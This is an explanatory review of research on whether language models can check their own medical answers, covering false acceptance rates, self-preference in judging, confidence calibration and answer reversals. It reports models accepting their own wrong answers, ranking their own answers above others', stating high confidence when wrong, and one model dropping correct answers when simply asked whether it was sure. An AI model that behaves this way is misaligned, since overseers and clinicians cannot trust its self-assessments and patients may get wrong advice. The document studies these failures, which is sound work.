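# Can language models reliably verify their own medical answers? Self-checking failures and the case for external judges

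## What does it mean for a model to check its own medical answer?

In research on language models, verification means asking a model whether a given answer to a question is correct. In self-verification, a model judges an answer that it produced. Developers of medical software have good reason to try this, because clinicians' time is expensive, the questions that patients and doctors type into a chatbot don't come with correct answers to check against, and a second call to the same model costs little. It is less clear that the second call adds any information.

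*HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses questions built from medical exams, and one of them illustrates the procedure. A 51-year-old man has had worsening breathlessness and fatigue for two months. His electrocardiogram shows an irregular rhythm, and an ultrasound shows an enlarged left ventricle that pumps out only 40% of its blood with each beat. What is the most likely cause of his heart condition? The paper's answer is chronic supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles and weakens the heart if it goes on long enough.

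Suppose a model answers "coronary artery disease", a common cause of a weak, enlarged ventricle but the wrong answer here. The model is the generator, and its reply is the candidate answer. The experimenter freezes the candidate, opens a new conversation, shows a verifier the question and the candidate, and asks for a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The verifier never sees the answer key. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this design in *Verification Mirage* for questions about medical images. They also ask the verifier for a confidence between 0 and 1 and a brief justification, and use the reference answer only to determine whether the candidate was right. Freezing the candidate lets them measure the quality of the check separately from the quality of the answer. The new conversation hides the generator's earlier reasoning from the verifier.

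### Three uses of a verdict

The simplest use of a check is to filter answers. The system sends accepted answers to the user, and after a rejection it either tries again or passes the question to a human. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested retrying through rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one, up to ten attempts.

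A developer can also send the verdict back to the generator, usually with the verifier's explanation, and ask for a revised answer. Repeating this creates a self-correction loop. Mistakes do more harm here than in a filter, because a wrong verdict in the first round becomes part of the input to the second.

The third use is grading, in which an evaluator adds up verdicts on many questions to produce a score for the generator. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that models already grade answers against expert-written criteria in health settings, where this is cheaper and faster than human grading. The grader is often an external judge, meaning a model other than the generator, partly because of doubts about self-verification.

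### Judging with an answer key and without one

Many graders do see an answer key, which changes the task so much that results from one setting do not carry over to the other. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formalize the difference in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A judge without a reference must decide whether a response belongs to the set of all correct answers to the question, while a judge with one only has to decide whether the response means the same thing as the reference. In the heart case, a grader with the key needs only enough vocabulary to see that coronary artery disease and supraventricular tachycardia are different conditions, but a grader without it needs to know enough cardiology to judge the answer itself.

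Chandak and colleagues compared how well models grade answers to competition mathematics problems with and without a reference answer. They used Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true grades and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Without the reference, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 0.72. With it, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 and a Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, so having the reference mattered far more than the size of the model.

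Even comparing a medical answer with the known correct one requires a language model, because a condition may have several names and string matching would reject valid synonyms. Jin and colleagues used a text-only model for this step, and a blinded expert agreed with it on 98 of 100 answers. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the same task and called it a "medical verifier". Because this verifier is given the correct answer, its reliability doesn't show whether a model can verify its own answers.

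Reference-guided grading also has faults. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely on references alone mark down correct answers that the references omit. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference with a false one and found that judges often ignored it and relied on what they had learned in training. The larger limitation is that a filter or a self-correction loop runs when someone wants an answer and no reference answer is available, so reference-guided grading is mostly useful for evaluations.

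### Why checking looked easier than answering

Finding a number that satisfies x³ − 2x − 21 = 0 takes some work, but checking x = 3 takes one line: 27 − 6 − 21 = 0. The same is true of Sudoku and of many problems in computer science, where a machine can quickly confirm a solution that might take it an enormous time to find. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) traces much of the optimism about self-checking to this argument from computational complexity, but questions whether it applies to language models. If a model answers by something close to retrieval from its training data, the number of steps a problem requires in theory has little bearing on whether the model is better at solving the problem or checking a solution.

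The assumption has since held up fairly well in mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended problems, three models checked their own solutions step by step and consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving the problems. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) bases a training method on the same idea, that inspecting a chain of deductions is easier than discovering a valid one.

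A diagnosis can't be checked by substitution, as the solution to an equation can. Coronary artery disease fits the man's breathlessness, fatigue and weak ventricle, so comparing the diagnosis with the findings reveals no contradiction. To reject it, the verifier has to infer that the irregular rhythm may be causing the other findings, which is the step the generator missed. *VeriDx* (2026), a system for checking diagnoses, looks for the core evidence for the disease, findings against it, similar diseases that remain possible and important tests that haven't been done. It treats missing information as unresolved, never as negative. Doing all this comes close to working up the case again.

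Lu and colleagues reached a similar view from experiments on open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Verification helped more on Sudoku, logic and school mathematics than on questions of specialised knowledge, where, they write, checking "requires essentially the same knowledge as solving". Jin and colleagues make the same point about images. If the generator misread a scan, the verifier must find the same lesion in the same picture after being shown a plausible wrong answer.

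Some medical claims are harder to check than to make. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. For *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five clinical experts to check health claims from Reddit against summaries of clinical trials. In the final round, which covered five claims, 20 of the 25 expert judgments were that none of the trials was relevant. The sample is tiny and Reddit posts are vaguer than exam questions, but the experts disagreed about the verdicts even with the retrieved evidence in front of them.

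For plain facts, though, there is good evidence that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. People often recognise a name they could not have recalled, and Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found the same in language models. They trained eight open models on invented facts, some of them medical, such as the name of a cure for a fictitious disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on real stock prices and basketball scores from years the training data probably covered thinly. A model might therefore recognise the name of a rare syndrome it had failed to produce.

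How much this helps with self-verification depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. Davidson and colleagues note that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A model checking its own mistakes always faces the harder kind, because it found the wrong answer likely enough to give. They also found that after training on a changed fact, models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as well. This is a problem for verifying medical answers, because medical recommendations change often and a model could accept outdated ones.

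### The four outcomes and what they cost

A verifier succeeds when it accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. Many papers call these the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR). "Positive" here means that the verifier accepted the answer, not that the patient has a disease.

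Jin and colleagues treat false acceptance as the safety-critical error in medicine. It endorses a wrong finding or diagnosis, so the next reader has less reason to question it. A false rejection withholds endorsement from a right answer, which often leads only to a second look. They add that the relative harm depends on how people use the verdict, and that false rejection does real damage in some settings. A filter that holds back correct advice in an emergency causes delay, and one that rejects too much gives clinicians many sound answers to review. In a loop of critique and revision, false rejection can also undo a correct answer. Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4, then a leading model, critique its own solutions to puzzles and planning problems, and it rejected valid solutions often enough that performance fell in almost every domain.

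### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a generator answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 800 right. A lenient verifier accepts 85% of the right answers (680) and 70% of the wrong ones (140). Of the 820 answers it passes, 17% are wrong, compared with 20% without a check. It rejects 180 answers, 120 of which are right. A stricter verifier accepts the same 85% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones, so 5.6% of the answers it passes are wrong.

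| | Accepts everything | Lenient verifier | Stricter verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers passed | 1,000 | 820 | 720 |
| Wrong answers among them | 200 (20%) | 140 (17%) | 40 (5.6%) |
| Plain accuracy of verdicts | 80% | 74% | 84% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 57.5% | 82.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The lenient verifier's 70% is realistic. Jin and colleagues measured an average of 71.0% across six small open-weight vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

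For the general case, let p be the generator's accuracy, f the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. Then:

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + p(1 − r)]

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by f / (1 − r), which is 0.82 for the lenient verifier and 0.24 for the stricter one. If a verifier accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, the factor is 1 and the check doesn't change the odds. Reducing false rejections would help the lenient verifier only a little. Even if it had accepted all 800 right answers, 15% of the answers it accepted would still have been wrong.

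Lu and colleagues make the same comparison with their main measure, "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy. It is about 3 percentage points for the lenient verifier and 14 for the stricter one. They warn against relying on a verifier's plain accuracy, and the first column of the table shows why. A program that prints "correct" every time catches no errors but scores 80%, which is better than the lenient verifier's 74%. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of the best constant answer, so when 10% of candidates are wrong, a useful verifier has to beat 90%.

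Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. It also doesn't change with the mix of right and wrong answers, which is why *Mind your prevalence!* recommends it for comparing results across test sets with different proportions of positive cases. Suppose the lenient verifier checks a weaker generator that gets only 400 of 1,000 questions right. The verifier's balanced accuracy is still 57.5%, but 420 of the 760 answers it passes, or 55%, are now wrong. The share of wrong answers that reach the user therefore also depends on the generator's accuracy.

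Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would give. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the general formula as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. The lenient verifier agrees with the truth on 74% of answers. Two raters accepting answers at random, at the same rates, would agree on 69.2%, so the verifier's kappa is 0.16. By a common convention that Joseph and colleagues cite, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. The experts in their own study reached a kappa of 0.124 on the overall verdict.

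With the same figures, an evaluator who uses the lenient verifier for grading would accept 820 of the first generator's answers and report an accuracy of 82%, close to the true 80%. The agreement is a coincidence, because the 140 false acceptances and 120 false rejections nearly cancel. For the weaker generator, the evaluator would report 76% when the true accuracy is 40%.

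## How often do models accept their own wrong answers about medical images?

The average false acceptance rate of 71.0% in the previous section comes from Jin and colleagues' VeriMap, the most complete audit so far. All six models they tested accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. These models were all small, and there is little comparable evidence on large commercial ones.

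### What the audit covers

Jin and colleagues tested open-weight models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-Multimodal are general-purpose models, while MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B had extra training on medical material. The questions came from five public collections. VQA-RAD and SLAKE cover radiology, PathVQA covers pathology, PMC-VQA uses figures from medical papers, and MedXpertQA contains expert-level exam problems.

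The questions fall into seven types, assigned by majority vote of three labels from language models. Some types mostly require looking at the image to tell what kind of scan it is, which organ it shows, where something is, or how many there are. The others require judging whether a disease is present, what caused a finding, or which of several plausible conditions fits best.

Each model first answered the questions, and a separate text-only model marked the answers against the reference answers. Each original model then judged each of its own answers, unchanged, in a new conversation. The prompt described the model as "a medical imaging verification expert", included the image, the question and the candidate answer, and told it to label the answer correct or incorrect. Testing six models on five collections gave 30 settings.

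### Acceptance rates by model

Across the 30 settings, the verifiers gave the wrong verdict 48.5% of the time on average. The false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate in 27 of the 30. The table gives each model's averages over the five collections. The false acceptance rates and balanced accuracies come from the paper, and the other two columns are calculated from them. The last column is the odds factor from the previous section, where 1 means the check adds no information.

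| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy | Effect of acceptance on the odds of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 91.9% | 2.8% | 52.7% | × 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.9% | 6.7% | 53.2% | × 0.93 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77.4% | 16.9% | 52.9% | × 0.93 |
| Lingshu-7B | 66.8% | 19.8% | 56.7% | × 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5% | 29.7% | 56.9% | × 0.80 |
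| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46.4% | 36.0% | 58.8% | × 0.72 |
| Average | 71.0% | 18.6% | 55.2% | × 0.87 |

The models differed much more in how often they accepted an answer than in how well they told right answers from wrong ones. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted almost every answer. Phi-4-Multimodal accepted fewer than half of the wrong answers, but it also rejected more than a third of the right ones. All six models had balanced accuracy within nine points of chance. At the average acceptance rates, if half of a model's answers were wrong, about 47% of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

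A control experiment for MirageCheck, the paper's proposed repair, gives similar evidence without using an answer key. The experiment took 255 cases in which Phi-4-Multimodal had accepted an answer and a different answer was available, then swapped in the other answer and kept the image and question the same. The model accepted both answers in 187 cases (73%). When the two answers were "yes" and "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases, although one answer had to be wrong. The sample contains only cases where the model had already accepted one answer, so it overstates how often this would happen in general, though Phi-4-Multimodal was the strictest of the six verifiers.

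Jin and colleagues also report that less accurate verifiers leaned further towards acceptance. They measured this lean as false acceptances minus false rejections, divided by the number of verdicts, and it rose by 12.3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in verifier error. Much of that rise could be arithmetic, because a generator that makes more mistakes gives its verifier more wrong answers to accept, which raises the measure even if the verifier is no more lenient. The false acceptance rate avoids this problem, and it rose by only 3.3 points, which could be chance (p = 0.116).

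### The spread between question sets

The paper reports slightly different averages in different places. The 71.0% in the abstract and main text matches the six-model average (70.97%) in the appendix of the latest version. The main results table in that version gives figures by question set, and these average 72.9%. They range from 68.2% to 76.1%, although the appendix gives the range as 68.3% to 75.9%. The false rejection rate works out to about 16% from the main table, compared with 18.6% in the breakdown by model. The paper doesn't explain these differences, but it restricts some comparisons to questions for which every method produced an output, so different tables may cover slightly different sets of answers.

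An earlier version reported a higher false acceptance rate, about 81% on average. It used a partly different set of six models and a prompt that also allowed the verdict "uncertain", either of which could explain the higher rate. Its appendix lists the generators' accuracy and the verifiers' error rates, which are enough to estimate how well a self-check would have worked as a filter. The last column below applies the formula from the previous section to the six-model averages.

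| Question set (earlier version) | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong among all answers | Wrong among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | 84.3% | 9.7% | 73.5% | 72% |
| VQA-RAD | 83.3% | 8.7% | 44.2% | 42% |
| PathVQA | 81.5% | 14.9% | 61.0% | 60% |
| SLAKE | 79.1% | 7.7% | 38.2% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA | 78.6% | 19.0% | 78.0% | 77% |

The generators were right on 22% of MedXpertQA questions and 62% of SLAKE questions, but false acceptance varied by less than six points. On every question set, filtering would have lowered the share of wrong answers by less than four points.

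The same version breaks the results down by question type. With the five question sets weighted equally, verifiers accepted 71% of wrong answers to questions about counting and measurement, and between 79% and 83% for the other six types. They accepted 82% of wrong answers about the type of scan, almost the same as for disease classification. This doesn't support the authors' conclusion at the time that a light self-check is enough for perceptual questions, such as naming the type of scan. Verification looked accurate on SLAKE's scan-type questions mainly because the generators had answered 85.5% of them correctly, leaving few errors to miss. Some of these figures rest on very few questions. VQA-RAD, for example, seems to contain only two on differential diagnosis.

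### Own errors and other models' errors

A high acceptance rate doesn't show that it matters who wrote the answer, since a verifier that accepts everything will also accept its own errors. The earlier version of the audit reported that the odds of a verifier error were 57 times higher when the generator had been wrong. But a program that always printed "correct" would produce an even stronger link, because it would fail exactly when the generator failed.

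The latest version addresses the problem with a cross-model test. Jin and colleagues collected the wrong answers of all six models on all five question sets. Every model then judged every wrong answer in a new conversation, with the same prompt and no indication of which model had written it. This produced 122,364 judgments, six for each of the 20,394 wrong answers.

Comparing raw acceptance rates would still mislead, because some verifiers are lenient with everyone and some generators make more plausible mistakes. The authors therefore fitted a regression that estimates these effects separately. In simplified form:

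log-odds of acceptance = leniency of the verifier + plausibility of the generator's errors + own-answer effect

The last term applies only when the same model is both generator and verifier. As an odds ratio, it ranged from 2.32 to 8.53 across the six verifiers, and all six were statistically significant (p < 0.001 after correction for multiple tests).

Odds here are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, so an odds ratio of 8.53 does not mean that a model is 8.53 times as likely to accept its own mistake. If a verifier accepted half of the comparable wrong answers from other models, it would accept about 70% of its own with an odds ratio of 2.32 and about 90% with 8.53. If it accepted 80% of other models' errors, the same ratios would give about 90% and 97%.

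The cause of the own-answer effect is less clear. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a model's wrong answers come disproportionately from questions it finds hard, where its judgments are unreliable whoever wrote the answer. It recommends comparing a judge's preference for its own wrong answer with its preference for a wrong answer from an equally capable model on the same question. In VeriMap, other models' errors include answers to questions the verifier can answer itself, which makes those errors easier to reject. Adjusting for lenient verifiers and plausible generators doesn't remove this advantage. The own-answer effect could therefore arise largely because a model lacks the same knowledge when it checks an answer as when it wrote it, without any preference for its own work. Either way, self-verification is weak on the errors it needs to catch, so the cause matters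 little to a developer who relies on it.

A model might also favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this in a balanced follow-up that included right answers. They measured how much more often each verifier accepted its own answers than other models' answers, separately for right and wrong answers. This preference was on average 7.09 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but the difference was unclear for most individual models. Verifiers also accept more than 80% of right answers anyway, which leaves less room for a preference to show. The evidence that models are especially prone to accepting their own errors, beyond a general preference for their own answers, is therefore much weaker than the odds ratios suggest.

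In the earlier version of the audit, using a different model as the verifier lowered false acceptance by roughly 12 to 20% across the question types, but total verifier error fell by only 2 to 5%. This suggests that the other models also rejected more of the right answers.

### Medical images and general images

Jin and colleagues ran a smaller comparison of five models on medical and general-purpose image benchmarks. For every model, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on the medical questions. They warn against concluding that medicine itself causes the gap, because the benchmarks can also differ in difficulty, answer format, and how much similar material was in the models' training data.

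The earlier version allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap difficulty could explain. Across 210 combinations of question type, model and question set, false acceptance rose by about 2 points for every 10-point rise in the generator's error rate. This relationship may be different for general images, but if it held there too, a generator whose error rate was 30 points higher on medical questions would have a false acceptance rate about 6 points higher on them. That would leave most of the gap unexplained.

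Models also accept wrong answers too readily outside medicine. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), Andrade, Cha and colleagues had multimodal models judge the work of AI agents from screenshots and records of the agents' actions. The judges tended to approve flawed work, even when judge and agent came from different model families and the judge saw none of the agent's own text. Judges favoring their own work therefore can't explain all of the leniency. In *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025), Wu, Li and colleagues studied vision-language models trained with reinforcement learning on general tasks. Choosing among several answers by self-verification improved performance less than taking the most common answer.

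### How reliable are the answer labels?

Measuring the false acceptance rate requires knowing which answers were wrong. A blinded expert agreed with the matcher, the text-only model that marked the answers, in 98 of 100 cases, but even a few bad labels could raise the rate. If the matcher misses a synonym and marks a right answer as wrong, a verifier's correct decision to accept that answer counts as a false acceptance.

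Labeling mistakes could change the false acceptance rate only slightly. Suppose the matcher marks 60 of 100 answers as wrong and the verifier accepts 71% of those 60. If two of the 60 labels were mistaken and the verifier had accepted both answers, the true false acceptance rate would be 70%. With seven such mistakes, roughly the most that is plausible given a sample of 100, it would be 67%.

The expert's check doesn't cover mistakes in the reference answers, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some ambiguity in the benchmarks remains. The matcher also gives no partial credit, so an answer that names the right disease but the wrong side of the body counts as wrong. Some of the false acceptances may therefore involve answers that were mostly right.

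The questions are also simpler than clinical work. They were chosen so that a reader could assess them from the image, whereas a radiologist may also need the patient's history, earlier scans or blood tests. The audit therefore provides little evidence about diagnoses that depend on such information. It also can't establish how often a hospital system would accept its own errors, since that would depend on the model, cases and instructions used.

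### Evidence from larger and commercial models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of VeriMap on large commercial models. The closest studies use different tasks. They suggest that problems with self-assessment persist in stronger models, but they do not measure how often those models accept their own wrong answers.

*HalluCXR* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on chest X-rays, using expected calibration error, the average gap between the two. The gap was about 41 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (a score of 0.411) and 11 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash (0.113). Stated confidence is a kind of self-assessment, but a poorly calibrated model might still judge its own answers usefully if it were more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

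Some older commercial models often failed to notice when an image didn't match the clinical description paired with it. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 detected 35.0% of these mismatches and GPT-4o detected 8.8%. A verifier that misses such conflicts will have trouble rejecting an answer that fits the text but not the image. However, these models are several generations old, and they were not checking their own answers.

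Asking a newer model to reconsider can produce the opposite error. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave an unnamed frontier model 60 questions with medical images from the Italian state examination for physicians. After each answer, they asked in the same conversation whether the model was sure and told it to reconsider carefully, without offering any argument or new information. The model changed 62.5% of its answers after the first challenge, and changed its answer 7.4 times on average over ten rounds of the same challenge. Repeated runs without a challenge differed on only about 5% of questions, so random variation explains little of this.

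Many of the abandoned answers were right. In earlier runs, the model had consistently answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, with or without the image. On those 38, across this challenge and a stronger one that cited three invented specialists, 99 of the 100 answers that had changed by the tenth round went from right to wrong. Nearly all of the starting answers were right and could hardly change for the better, so the 62.5% figure is more informative. It reflects pressure within a conversation, whereas VeriMap's verifiers saw an answer in a new conversation, with no hint that anyone doubted it. A developer could therefore get too many acceptances from a self-check in a new conversation and too many reversals from one that challenges the model.

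The evidence on whether recent commercial models favour their own medical answers is better, but it comes from text rather than images. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. The measure of self-preference was the average rank an answer received from the seven other models minus the rank it received from the model that wrote it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model does not appear to favour itself merely because it writes well.

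All eight models, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest, favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this preference slightly, by about 0.09 places. These results make it less likely that the preference is limited to small models. But a model can rank its own sound answer too highly without accepting a wrong one, so the study does not provide a false acceptance rate.

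Results outside medicine are less consistent. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored their own and one another's selections. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average, but no significant self-preference remained once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and for two judges that barely distinguished good selections from bad. Ansari and colleagues also held quality constant by comparing ranks for the same answer, so the difference between the two studies more likely comes from the tasks or the models.

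## Does the same failure appear in text-only medical questions?

The evidence from text-only questions is less direct. Most researchers have measured whether rechecking improves a model's answers, and few have counted how many wrong answers the model accepts when it rechecks them. One experiment with GPT-4o includes enough detail to calculate a false acceptance rate of at least about half. Other studies suggest that older models could barely tell their right answers from their wrong ones. But when models judge short medical statements that they did not write, many models reject too many of the statements.

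### Ten rounds of self-review

*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tested two models that newer ones have since replaced, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. MedQA's questions come from US medical licensing exams, HeadQA's come from Spanish specialist exams, and PubMedQA's are about the findings in research abstracts.

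Each model first wrote out its reasoning step by step and chose an answer. A second prompt then described the model as a critical reviewer and showed it the question, the answer and the reasoning. If the model reported no error, the loop stopped. Otherwise it wrote new reasoning and a new answer and reviewed those, repeating this up to ten times.

| Question set | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after |
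|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,273 questions) | 87.8% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| HeadQA (244) | 91.4% | 90.6% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (500) | 70.8% | 69.0% | 71.6% | 69.6% |

These changes are small. GPT-4o answered about 13 more questions correctly on MedQA, two fewer on HeadQA and nine fewer on PubMedQA, and a second run could easily reverse the HeadQA result. More rounds didn't help either. Accuracy usually settled after a few, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MedQA went up and down from one round to the next.

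A small net change in accuracy can mean that a model revised almost nothing, or that it corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted corrections and new errors separately for 29 open-weight models on non-medical tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points, even though it made 19.1% of the initially correct answers wrong.

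GPT-4o mostly left its medical answers alone. On each of the three question sets, it kept more than 85% of them without any revision.

### A minimum false acceptance rate

That figure sets a lower bound on GPT-4o's false acceptance rate on PubMedQA. The bound is derived from the published numbers; Zhan and colleagues do not report it.

GPT-4o got 146 of the 500 PubMedQA questions wrong (29.2%). It revised fewer than 15% of its answers, which means at most 74. Even if all 74 revisions had gone to wrong answers, GPT-4o would still have accepted the other 72 wrong answers, or 49% of them. In general, if e is the share of answers that are wrong and v is the share that the model revises, then:

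false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − v/e

The drop in accuracy slightly raises the minimum number of wrong answers that GPT-4o must have accepted. It finished with nine fewer right answers than it started with, so at least nine of its revisions changed answers that had been right. At most 65 revisions changed wrong answers, so GPT-4o must have accepted at least 81 of the 146 wrong answers, or 55%. Both figures assume that GPT-4o revised as many wrong answers as the published numbers allow. If it had revised right and wrong answers equally often, it would have accepted more than 85% of the wrong ones.

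The same calculation can't show that GPT-4o accepted any of its wrong answers on MedQA. It was wrong on only 12.2% of those questions and may have revised up to 15% of its answers, so it could have rejected every wrong one. The same problem applies to HeadQA, where 8.6% of its answers were wrong.

However, even perfect error detection on MedQA would have done little good in this loop. If GPT-4o had rejected all of its roughly 155 wrong answers, at most 35 of its revisions could have been to answers that were already right. Since the net gain was only 13 questions, it could have corrected no more than 48 of the 155 wrong ones. Such a model would be useful for filtering out wrong answers but poor at replacing them.

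The PubMedQA lower bound is compatible with the average of 71% that Jin and colleagues measured for small models on medical images, but the two designs differ. In the PubMedQA test, GPT-4o saw its earlier reasoning as well as its answer, which may have made it more likely to accept the answer again. It also had to write a new answer if it rejected the old one, whereas it could accept with a single word. Some PubMedQA reference answers may also be debatable, so a few of the "false" acceptances may have been reasonable.

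### Confidence in right and wrong answers

A developer could ask the model for a confidence score instead of a verdict and treat low confidence as a rejection. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found very little difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

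The researchers took 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties and used GPT-4 to reword each one twice, for a total of 1,965 questions. Twelve models answered them and gave each of the four options a confidence score, with the scores adding up to 100%. Average confidence across the models was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The table shows eight of the twelve models.

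| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% | 1.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% | 5.9 |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 87.2% | 85.6% | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 58.6% | 56.5% | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% | −1.2 |
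| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.5% | 76.4% | −1.9 |

The paper's abstract gives 5.4 points as the largest gap, but its table shows 5.9 for Llama-3-70B. Four of the twelve models were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

GPT-4o's average confidence was 5.4 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the standard deviation within each group was about 15 points, so the two groups' scores largely overlap. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen right answer would have a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

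Less accurate models also tended to be more confident. Omar and colleagues report a correlation of −0.40 between a model's accuracy and its average confidence in its right answers. The tendency is loose and has clear exceptions, such as Qwen2-72B. That model was less accurate than most of the stronger models, yet its overall confidence averaged 57.7%, almost exactly its accuracy of 57.8%. It looks excellent by the usual test of calibration, but its average confidence differed by only 2.1 points between right and wrong answers, so its scores would be little help in finding the wrong ones.

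Confidence scores can also cluster so tightly that no threshold separates more accurate answers from less accurate ones. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* compared models' certainty, on a scale up to 10, with the accuracy of their answers about radiology reports. The correlation was never above 0.124. Grok gave 69.2% of its answers a 10, and GPT-4o mini gave 84.0% of its answers a 9.

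### Questions without a correct option

Exam questions normally include a correct option, so a model can choose the least bad one without being sure of it. MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical questions, includes some whose correct answer is missing from the options and others that have no knowable answer. A model that confidently picks one of the remaining options has in effect accepted a wrong answer.

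*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, the small GPT-4.1-nano and the much stronger GPT-5.5, on this set. For each question, the models gave an answer and a confidence score, and indicated whether they needed more information.

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
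| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |
| Chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one | 58% | 82% |

On the last measure, GPT-4.1-nano is close to the rough estimate for GPT-4o above, and GPT-5.5 is far better. A developer who used GPT-5.5's confidence to decide which answers a doctor should review first would catch many more errors than by picking answers at random. But GPT-5.5 failed to detect about a third of the missing answers, and it gave its wrong answers high confidence on average. A seemingly strict threshold, such as 80%, could therefore accept many of them.

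*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, replacing the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The five models, which included GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, differed widely in how often they chose this option, and some kept giving wrong answers with high confidence.

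This test is hard to interpret because the new choice isn't strictly true. A model that knows the diagnosis has enough information, and only the correct option is missing. The researchers also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete, and treated steady confidence as a fault. But the warnings removed no information, so a model that ignored them and kept the right answer was responding reasonably. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84% whatever the warning. Its stated confidence was slightly lower than its accuracy, so overconfidence was not universal.

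### Asking "Are you sure?"

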